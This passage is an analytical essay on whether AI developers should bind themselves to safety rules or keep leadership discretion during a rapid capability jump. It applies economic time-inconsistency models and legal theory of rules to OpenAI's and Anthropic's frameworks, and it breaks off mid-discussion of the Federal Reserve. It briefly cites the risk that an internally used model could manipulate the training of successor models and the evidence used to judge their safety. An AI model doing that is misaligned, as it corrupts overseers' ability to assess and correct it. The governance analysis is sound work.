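# Binding rules versus leadership discretion in AI developers' decisions during a rapid capability jump

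## What AI developers decide when capabilities jump, and who decides

A company that builds advanced AI models can set rules in advance for what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, or it can leave the decision to its leaders' discretion. A rule states what the company will do under given conditions and leaves little choice once those conditions occur. Discretion lets leaders choose whatever looks best at the time, given what people then know. The choice between rules and discretion is an old one in monetary policy and constitutional law, and the companies at the front of AI development now face it too, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

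The standard illustration is Ulysses and the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses wants to hear them and live. He knows that the song will change his mind about where to steer, so he tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. The ropes are a precommitment, an act that makes a later change of course impossible or difficult. A rule alone would have been weaker, because Ulysses could have stayed at the helm and broken it once he heard the song. But the ropes also had a drawback, since they would have kept him from helping if the ship had sprung a leak.

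Most real arrangements lie somewhere between full discretion and a rule that nobody can escape. A developer's leaders might privately resolve to follow a rule, promise it publicly and lose face if they break it, or accept a constraint that someone else may lift in an emergency. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, some items are public goals on which the company will grade itself openly, and Anthropic states that they are not hard commitments. Other promises apply only where Anthropic can be confident that rival developers are doing the same. How binding a promise is depends on how much judgment its wording leaves and on the consequences of breaking it, which may be minor even when the wording is strict.

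### One if-then commitment, step by step

A developer's rules about dangerous models are in its safety framework, a published policy on severe risks that links what its models can do to safeguards, reports or decisions. These frameworks are built from if-then commitments, which state that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain measures before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes such commitments for cyberattacks, among other risks. It concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each kind of risk, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of ability that call for further measures.

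When a new model is ready, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For each test, the company chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders.

The group then judges whether the model has reached the threshold. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Test scores inform this judgment but don't settle it, because OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can also ask for deeper study, including work by outside experts. It therefore already has some discretion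 in deciding whether the "if" half of the commitment is met.

If OpenAI finds that a model's capability is High, it must guard the model against theft during development. Before release, it must have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask for, or limiting access to trusted customers. Before large-scale use inside the company, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts in harmful ways its developer did not intend. A second report lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk.

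If the safeguards for a High model are not ready, OpenAI delays the release or limits it to a narrower form that the group considers safe enough. A model is at Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Under the framework's strictest rule, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text does not specify those safeguards. OpenAI had no model at that level when it wrote the text, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

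### Who takes the decisions

When capabilities jump, a developer must decide whether to start or continue training a model, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. Release gets most of the attention, because that is when outsiders can misuse the model. But training a model carries risk even if nobody uses it, because a thief could copy it. A model used internally may write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Anthropic warns that such a model could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence people use to judge their safety. OpenAI's framework also covers significant agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that the company deploys only internally.

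The table below lists the main roles at OpenAI as of April 2025 and the powers that Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in April 2026. The LTBT is a body outside Anthropic's management that has powers over the company's board. Anthropic (2026) records the April 2026 change in the version history of its policy.

| Who | Powers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Takes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk |
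| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assesses capabilities and safeguards, and recommends what to do |
| OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee | The committee reviews decisions and can require reports; the board may reverse a decision or order a different course |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives regular briefings, can request outside review of the company's risk reports, and approves the choice of reviewers |

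The chief executive holds the strongest position at OpenAI. The company's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, has the last word on changes to the framework, and can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can overrule the chief executive, but in a fast-moving case that depends on directors hearing of the decision in time. OpenAI has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. This shortens the advisory process, but the chief executive still has the final say.

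The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers at Anthropic concern the evidence about risk and don't let it veto training or release. Pausing is now mostly at Anthropic's discretion. The company dropped its earlier commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it added wording that it says was meant to clarify that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

### Why a jump is the hard case

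A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is fast compared with the time needed to assess it and revise safeguards. The best-known measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

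Doubling every 3.6 months comes to roughly a tenfold rise in a year. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year. At this pace, a company that reviewed its framework only once a year would find models handling tasks about ten times as long at each review as at the previous one.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double seems more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger human testers, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler did not test.

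A broader objection is that METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, developers have more time than the trend suggests, at least for dangers that depend on long, messy projects. The objection probably matters less for hacking, where a model can check for itself whether an attack has worked.

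The evidence can also be hard to interpret. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for models that automate AI research and development is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For this to count, overall AI capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the rate expected without much help from AI and twice the fastest rate seen over at least three earlier generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

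METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the investigators found capabilities advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. The bottom of that range is well below Anthropic's threshold and the top is far above it. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the same findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026).

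Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. Full access would not have removed the doubt, because much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to interpret it. Although the threshold was precise, it was still unclear whether it had been met, and the company bound by the rule holds the best evidence on that question.

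The same findings suggest that the pace of progress may rise. Cotra estimates how much help researchers must be getting if overall progress is twice as fast as before. Progress comes from computing power and better methods, so if only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the speed of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so the labor input must have risen about fourfold to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but if stronger models speed up research further, developers will have less time to revise their rules with each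 round of improvement.

The acceleration surprised even people who follow the field professionally. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Developers did not foresee it any better when they wrote their safety frameworks, parts of which are now outdated. An early version of Anthropic's policy tested models on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and public models have since exceeded that range on METR's measure. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It now holds that nobody can specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or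 which safeguards will then suffice. Anthropic revised its policy four times between its February rewrite and July.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that pauses to finish its safeguards may see a less careful rival release an equally capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic both address this possibility in their frameworks. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic goes further and declines to commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

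Under these conditions, leaders who keep their discretion can talk themselves out of caution without acting in bad faith. If an estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, they can favor the more reassuring end, and the case for doing so will sound better in a week when a competitor is about to release. A strict rule removes that temptation, but it can require the wrong action because companies have to guess in advance what dangers they will face. The rule may halt work on a model whose risks are manageable, and take a careful company's safety researchers away from the most capable systems while other companies continue. Or it may require nothing at all, because the danger has come in a form that no threshold describes.

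## Why leaders who promise caution later have reason to relax it

Better judgment may not be enough to stop leaders from talking themselves out of caution. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a policymaker who wants exactly what society wants and knows what every action will do. They showed that even this policymaker can do worse by choosing freely at each moment than by following a rule. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) mentions tax rates and monetary policy among the decisions affected.

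The older case for rules rested on human weakness. Milton Friedman wanted central banks to increase the money supply by the same percentage every year, whatever the state of the economy. Blinder (2019) writes in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn’t* that Friedman thought the economy was too complicated to steer, forecasts were poor, recessions mostly cured themselves, and nothing weeded out bad policymakers. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion still looked like the better choice until 1977, because a competent central bank could adopt any good policy a rule might prescribe without being bound by the rule. Kydland and Prescott undercut that argument by identifying time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best in advance is no longer best for the decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out.

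### Flood plains and patents

Suppose that society is better off if nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain, but that once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will never build these defenses. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that once enough of them have moved in, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build houses there, and the government then builds the levees. It made the sensible choice at every stage and still ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, which a law against building on the flood plain would have prevented.

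Patents pose the same problem. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. A government that decided each case by what was best at the time would cancel every patent, and inventors would soon stop relying on them. Hardly anyone proposes this, and people instead debate how long patents should last, comparing rules by their effects and picking one that works well. Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to choose economic policy the same way.

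In their two-period mathematics, a policymaker who chooses in the second period considers everything that will follow from the choice. The best plan made in advance also accounts for how people behave in the first period because they anticipate that choice. The term that discretion leaves out is the product of two quantities: how far the later policy shifts people's earlier choices, and how much those earlier choices matter to society. If either is zero, discretion does as well as the best plan. Flood planning raises this problem because people decide where to build in anticipation of what the government will do, whereas the river is unaffected by the government's intentions.

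### The inflation model

The best-known application is to inflation. Firms and workers agree on prices and wages in advance, using the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, output rises for a while above its normal level. A central bank that dislikes inflation but would like more output can be described by a loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

L = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

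Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. In the second, b(π − πᵉ) is how far surprise inflation pushes output above normal, and k is how far above normal the bank would like it to be. The number λ is the weight the bank puts on output.

A bank with the public's interests at heart can still have a positive k. Barro and Gordon point out in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) that taxes and unemployment benefits may leave people working less than would be best for everyone, so citizens themselves would welcome a boost to employment. Nor is conflict between groups necessary. Stokey notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) that Kydland and Prescott's result applies even to a society of identical households.

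Under discretion, people form their expectations first and the bank then chooses inflation. It can no longer affect πᵉ, so it treats πᵉ as fixed and finds the lowest loss by setting the derivative to zero:

2π + 2λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

People understand the bank's aims and expect the inflation it will actually choose, so πᵉ = π. With no surprise inflation, the equation reduces to π = λbk. If a rule holds inflation at zero and people believe it, then π = πᵉ = 0.

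If λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, discretion gives inflation of 2 and a loss of 4 + 8 = 12, while the rule gives a loss of 8. Output is at its normal level in both cases, so the bank with discretion gets higher inflation but no extra output.

The rule is hard to keep because the bank gains by breaking it when people trust it. When people expect zero inflation, the bank's best choice is inflation of about 1.33, which lowers the loss to 5.33. If people come to expect 1.33, its best choice rises to about 1.78, and it keeps rising with expectations until both reach 2. Setting inflation at zero when people expect 2 would then push output below normal and raise the loss to 18.

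| What people expect | What the bank does | Inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Breaks the rule | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Zero | Keeps the rule | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Chooses what is best at the time | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | Holds inflation at zero anyway | 0 | 18 |

Barro and Gordon call the outcome in the top row cheating. It is the best of the four, but people who understand the bank's incentives will not keep expecting zero inflation from a bank that is free to cheat. A bank that pursues the best outcome therefore ends up in the third row instead of the second.

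Even well-meaning, far-sighted policymakers face this problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is not that they are "stupid or evil". The bank may consider the whole future and still choose inflation of 2, because people have already formed their expectations and the bank is right to take them as given. More information would not help, since the bank in the model already knows everything relevant. It needs a way to convince people, before they commit themselves, that it will not use its freedom later.

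Government debt shows how large the temptation can be. Barro and Gordon put US public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so each percentage point of surprise inflation would have reduced its real value by about $10 billion. By comparison, the government earned about $8 billion that year by creating money. Existing bondholders could not have avoided the loss, but investors who saw it coming would have demanded higher interest beforehand. A government therefore gains from being able to promise that it will not create surprise inflation.

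### Applying the argument to an AI developer

The same reasoning can be applied to AI companies, but only by analogy, because Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments. A developer might promise to hold back any dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. In response, a safety researcher might turn down a better-paid job to work there, legislators might decide that voluntary commitments are enough for now, and a rival that had planned to rush its next release might spend a few more months testing because it no longer fears being overtaken.

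Once they have all done this, the developer has the researcher, the light regulation and less pressure from its rival. If its next model turns out to be dangerous, the promise requires it to wait. But releasing early would now bring in revenue and extend its lead, and it already has much of what the promise was meant to secure. Its leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer if they are ahead. In the model, π is how far they relax their caution, πᵉ is how much relaxation others expect, and k is how much further ahead they want to be.

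If the others expect the developer to relax its caution, the researcher goes elsewhere, the legislators act and the rival speeds up. By the time the developer does relax, they have already adjusted, so it takes on extra risk and gains little advantage, much as a central bank with discretion gets inflation without extra output.

The analogy holds to the extent that people act on the promise and their actions matter, which are the two quantities in Kydland and Prescott's missing term. The first condition is probably easy to meet, since people sometimes rely on a stated threshold more heavily than its wording justifies. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that inflation was under control. As Blinder recounts, this meant only that rates would not rise before then, but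 investors took 6.5% as the trigger for an increase. By January 2014 unemployment had fallen to 6.6%, and the Fed, which did not want to raise rates, returned to vaguer language. A developer that names a capability threshold may create similar expectations, even if its framework calls for holistic judgment.

The analogy does not hold for decisions whose results depend very little on what others expected the company to do. Whether a thief can copy a model, or whether a safeguard stops misuse, depends almost entirely on the model and the safeguard. Leaders with discretion may make mistakes on such questions, but time inconsistency does not put them at a disadvantage. Much safety work is of this kind, so the argument applies to a smaller share of a developer's decisions than of a central bank's.

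A developer also differs from the central bank in the model, which suffers the full loss of 12 and would gladly accept a rule that cut it to 8. A developer's leaders would bear only part of the harm from a serious accident, and much of the benefit of an early release would go to their company. Outsiders therefore have more reason to want a binding rule than the model suggests, and the company has less reason to adopt one.

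The model also assumes that people know how the bank thinks and predict its decisions correctly on average, which is doubtful during a capability jump. McCallum (1996), in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, observes that economists have a well-developed theory of expectations within a settled policy regime but "virtually no theory at all" of expectations during the transition from one regime to another. Staff, regulators and rivals are in a similar transition during a jump. They may fail to foresee that a developer will relax its promise, and the developer would then gain by surprising them, at least once. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only partial predictability, so the temptation to relax a promise is more likely to carry over to AI than the prediction that everyone will anticipate it.

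### Four reasons for departing from a plan

Leaders may depart from a plan because of temptation, new information, a change in their values, or a change in how others behave, so not every broken promise is a case of time inconsistency. Only temptation and changed values are arguments against discretion itself.

In a case of temptation, the facts are as the leaders foresaw and their goals are the same. The only change is that other people have relied on the promise, so the leaders now gain by breaking it. Because they could have predicted this when they made the promise, it was never worth much without something to hold them to it.

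New information can be a good reason to relax caution. Tests may show that a model is less dangerous than the company feared, or that a safeguard works better than expected. If the people who made the plan would have wanted it changed on learning this, a rule that forbids the change only does harm. Some news can be written into the rule beforehand. In a version of Barro and Gordon's model where the benefit of surprise inflation varies, the ideal rule allows more inflation when the benefit is unusually high and less when it is unusually low. It is harder to write a rule for events that nobody foresaw, which are the main reason to leave leaders some discretion.

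Ulysses feared that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. Kydland and Prescott instead assume that society's goals stay fixed, and they distinguish their problem from one the economist Robert Pollak studied earlier, in which successive generations have different preferences. A developer could face Pollak's problem too. A new chief executive may care less about safety than the last one, or the founders may come to care more about winning after several years of competition. People who foresee such a change have reason to limit what later leaders can do. Their case is weaker if the later leaders have better values, and someone has to judge whether they do.

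Rivals may also change their behavior for reasons unrelated to the developer's promise. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a developer that withholds its own may protect nobody. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both allow for this, and a rule can include such a condition without giving leaders full discretion. But if a rival slowed down because it trusted the developer's promise, a developer that takes advantage of the slowdown is giving in to temptation, even though the rival's behavior has changed.

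Leaders tempted to relax safeguards will usually describe the decision as a response to new information, and they may believe it, especially when the evidence is as open to interpretation as METR's findings on the pace of progress at Anthropic. The direction of a company's changes over time offers some evidence of whether that description is accurate. Under Barro and Gordon's ideal rule, good and bad surprises balance out, and the bank sometimes has to be stricter than it would like. Honest responses to news about AI should likewise sometimes tighten safeguards and sometimes loosen them. A long run of loosening suggests temptation, although a company whose early fears were exaggerated would show the same pattern.

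### Reputation as a substitute for a rule

A developer makes more than one promise, and people remember whether it kept the last one. Barro and Gordon ask whether concern for its reputation could make a central bank keep its promises without a formal rule. In their model, people trust the bank as long as it does what they expect. If it cheats, they spend one period expecting the inflation rate it would choose under discretion, and then trust it again.

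In the example above, a bank that breaks a rule of zero inflation cuts its loss today from 8 to 5.33, a gain of 2.67. Its loss next period then rises from 8 to 12, an increase of 4. If q is the weight the bank puts on next period compared with today, it keeps the rule when 4q is at least 2.67, so q must be at least two-thirds. If q is one-half, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.29. If q is one-quarter, it is about 0.91. Reputation still helps in these cases, but it supports a weaker rule than the ideal one.

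Barro and Gordon's own version is less favorable because it assumes that each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit as the last. The gain from breaking a zero-inflation rule then equals the next period's loss before discounting, so a central bank that discounts the future at all will break the rule. The best rule it can sustain sets inflation between zero and the discretionary rate, and closer to the discretionary rate the more the bank discounts the future.

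Barro and Gordon expect governments to discount the future heavily in wartime, so reputation restrains them least then. During a capability jump, leaders who think the next AI model will decide which company stays ahead have similar reason to ignore what people will think of them a year later. In Barro and Gordon's model, reputation provides no restraint if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so people expect it there whatever happens before. The threat of lost trust then has no force in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Few people at AI companies could name a last round with certainty, but believing that one is close would weaken the restraint.

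Punishment also requires people to know when a promise has been broken. Barro and Gordon note that if inflation depends partly on events outside the bank's control, people will sometimes punish a bank that did nothing wrong. Longer punishments deter more, but they also do more harm when they are mistaken. Statistical offices publish inflation figures regularly, whereas most of the evidence on whether a developer has crossed a threshold stays inside the company. Outsiders will often be unfair if they punish every suspicious decision, but they may never punish anyone if they wait for proof.

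### Whether decision-makers give in

Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, thinks the theory misdescribes central bankers. Within a few years of Kydland and Prescott's paper, Paul Volcker at the Fed and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain brought inflation down at great economic cost. Blinder observes that neither gave in to the temptation the theory describes, which they had probably never heard of. They succeeded through "tough-minded discretionary applications of tight money", without the commitment devices that academics recommended. Blinder (1999) surveyed central bankers and academic economists for *Central Bank Credibility*, and both groups rated a bank's track record highly as a source of credibility and rated precommitment poorly.

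Volcker, however, evidently thought that resolve needed some support. From 1979 the Fed aimed to slow money growth and let interest rates move freely. In a memoir that Blinder quotes, Volcker wrote that this imposed a discipline the Fed had lacked and left it "lashed to the mast". The constraint was loose, since Volcker dropped the policy in 1982 and kept the Fed's reputation for fighting inflation.

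The years before Volcker are harder to reconcile with Blinder's view. McCallum compared actual US interest rates with those prescribed by the Taylor rule, a formula that sets higher rates when inflation or output is too high. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, the Fed kept rates at least three percentage points below the prescribed level. This fits the theory that central bankers gave in to temptation, but it fits equally well with a simpler explanation McCallum mentions, that some central banks had not yet accepted that inflation depended on monetary policy.

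McCallum's position lies between Blinder's and the theorists'. McCallum accepts that central bankers would like more output than normal, so that k is positive, but argues that thoughtful ones realize surprises will not achieve this on average and can choose to act as if surprises were unavailable. In the model, such a bank takes π − πᵉ as fixed, so its best choice is zero inflation. But a bank that people trust would still gain 2.67 by breaking its word in any one period. McCallum's solution works if leaders have the discipline to pass up this gain and others can recognize that they have it. A central bank can show its discipline over decades of decisions, but Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, so people have a much shorter record by which to judge it.

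### Who enforces the commitment

If self-discipline is not enough, a government might sign a contract with its central bank that penalizes the bank for inflation. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), McCallum also objects to this solution, arguing that such contracts "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency. The government has to impose the penalty, but it also wants higher output, so it may let the bank off. A board or trust that oversees an AI company could be in the same position if it shares the company's interest in releasing the model.

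Moving the problem to a new enforcer can still help if that enforcer has less to gain from giving way or cannot give way quickly. Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress write the rules of economic policy into law and let changes take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. By then, the people tempted by the present situation would have little to gain. For AI, the delay itself is a problem. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, models will handle tasks about a hundred times as long after two years. The delay would hold a company to its promise, but the promise would have been made about far less capable models.

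The political theorist Jon Elster helped make Ulysses a standard example of precommitment, but he later doubted that the story fits groups. Many writers have seen constitutions as a way for a people to protect itself from its own unwise decisions. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) traces the comparison back to Spinoza, who cited the Persian kings' inability to repeal their own laws. But in the book's preface, Elster (2000) reports being swayed by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors want to bind other people and never themselves. Elster thinks this view is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding.

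Kydland and Prescott's argument can survive this doubt. In their flood plain example, the later government must be unable to build the levees, but it doesn't matter whether the same people imposed that limit. Elster's point does change how to read a safety framework. Its supporters may be trying to restrain colleagues who favor speed, future executives or, when they call for industry-wide rules, their competitors. They may have good reasons, but the people they restrain never agreed to the limits and will look for a way around them. The framework may not bind the people at the top at all. OpenAI's leaders must follow its framework but also have the final say on changing it, so it restrains them less firmly than it restrains their staff.

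## Why fixed rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee

In the basic inflation model a credible rule always beats discretion, but nothing unexpected ever happens there. Real central banks face oil shortages, financial panics and pandemics after people have already settled their wages and prices. A shock to output, ε, adds such events to the model:

L = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) + ε − k)²

The shock averages zero, and its variance σ² measures how large shocks tend to be. People form their expectations before the shock arrives, and the bank chooses inflation after seeing it. *Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) compared rules and discretion in a model of this kind.

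If a rule holds inflation at zero, the bank cannot offset the shock, so the shock falls entirely on output. The expected loss is λ(k² + σ²).

A bank with discretion again sets the derivative of its loss to zero, which gives

π = λbk − λbε/(1 + λb²)

The term λbk is the same useless inflation as before. The other term reflects the benefit of discretion. The bank allows more inflation when a bad shock hits and less when a good one does, so only a fraction 1/(1 + λb²) of the shock reaches output.

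Compared with the rule, discretion therefore adds λ²b²k² to the expected loss through higher inflation and removes λ²b²σ²/(1 + λb²) by cushioning shocks. Discretion comes out ahead when the saving exceeds the cost, which simplifies to

σ² > k²(1 + λb²)

With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, the variance must exceed 24. The table gives expected losses for shocks of three sizes, each equally likely to push output up or down. The last column shows the losses under an ideal rule that sets in advance how inflation will respond to every shock.

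| Size of shock | Variance | Fixed rule | Discretion | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 12.5 | 15 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 26 | 24 | 20 |

The more a bank is tempted to raise output, the larger the unforeseen shocks must be to justify giving it discretion. Because k is squared, a bank that wants twice as much extra output should have discretion only if the variance of the shocks is four times as high, which means shocks twice as large.

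For an AI developer, k is how much further ahead its leaders want to be, and ε is news about a model's dangers that nobody expected when the company made its promise. A capability jump brings more such news, which strengthens the case for discretion. But it may also convince leaders that the next model will determine who wins, which raises k and strengthens the case for the rule. If k and the typical size of ε both double, the comparison between the rule and discretion does not change.

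The condition also favors discretion, because the bank in the model sees the shock perfectly. If the bank sees only part of the shock in time to respond, only the variance of that part counts toward the 24. METR's investigators could not measure the speed-up at Anthropic precisely, even with access to internal data. Leaders with such uncertain evidence gain less from discretion than the size of the surprise suggests.

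### Why nobody can write the ideal rule

The ideal rule beats both alternatives at every size of shock, so the case for discretion depends on that rule being impossible to write. Kocherlakota (2016) therefore counts only shocks that "can't be encoded into a rule". Discretion then does better if the central bank's bias toward inflation is small compared with those shocks. The result holds for both average losses and a worst-case standard. The worst-case standard matters because nobody knows the variance of events that have never happened.

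Flood and Isard distinguish recurring events from those policymakers seldom experience. A central bank can study ordinary recessions and base a rule on what it learns. It cannot do this for wars, market panics or "horizon-expanding inventions", and Flood and Isard think that attempts to commit to a response beforehand "seem far fetched". Even when policymakers foresee an event, they may not know exactly how to respond. When stock prices collapsed in October 1987, economists broadly agreed that central banks should supply money to the financial system, but nobody could say with much confidence how much to leave there once prices had settled.

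Rules can also fail because the words in them are general. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. He later called this feature of rules "open texture" and traced it to two limits on rule-makers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until an unforeseen case arises, they have not decided what they want done about it.

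Defining "vehicle" more precisely doesn't necessarily help. Course notes from Pomona College describe a definition that would let helicopters land in the park but keep out children's large battery-powered toy cars. Hart's answer to such cases was that people manage to follow rules because most uses of most rules are clear. That is less reassuring for a safety framework, because a park keeper deals mostly with ordinary cars, while a developer consults its capability thresholds precisely when a model can do something new.

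Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that a rule settles even its core cases. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller imagined local people wanting to set up a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose.

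Schauer's account of rules explains why such cases keep arising. A rule covers a category, such as vehicles, that usually goes with the harm its makers care about, such as noise or danger, but the match is never perfect. The ban covers too much when it excludes the memorial, and too little when it lets in a brass band at midnight. A capability threshold has the same problem. A model may succeed at every hacking test yet pose little danger because its developer has given it only to a few trusted customers. Another may stay below every threshold and do harm in a way nobody thought to test for.

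Rule-makers can reduce these errors by adding detail, but the extra work is not always worthwhile. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone drives, while a court settles the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, afterward. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to interpret and apply. A rule is therefore worth writing for situations that arise often, since lawmakers do the work once and everyone uses the result. For a rare situation, it usually takes less work to wait until it arises and decide then.

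Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed that content is. A rule can have many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so a rule may fit its purpose poorly because it is too simple rather than because it was written in advance. But a developer can add exceptions only for situations it can imagine.

The first model able to automate AI research will arrive only once, and its developer will know far more about it then than it does now. On cost alone, Kaplow's analysis therefore favors a standard, but there are two reasons to prefer a rule. First, people can adjust their behavior only to requirements they know beforehand, so a promise to act responsibly is of little use to a rival or a legislator. Second, a court interprets the standard in Kaplow's example, while a developer usually interprets its own, and does so when a lenient reading would benefit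 it most.

### The Federal Reserve's promise of 2020

The Federal Reserve's recent history shows how a carefully designed commitment can fail. The Fed held its main interest rate near zero from December 2008 to December 2015, then began raising it because unemployment had fallen to 5%, close to the 4.9% that officials thought was as low as it could go without pushing inflation up. That estimate was too high. By July 2019 unemployment was 3.7% and inflation was still below the Fed's 2% target. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) describes a growing agreement among policymakers that the rate increases had been a mistake.

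The Fed adopted a framework on August 27, 2020 to prevent a repeat. After a long spell of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. It would also respond to shortfalls in employment, but would no longer raise rates just because employment looked too high.

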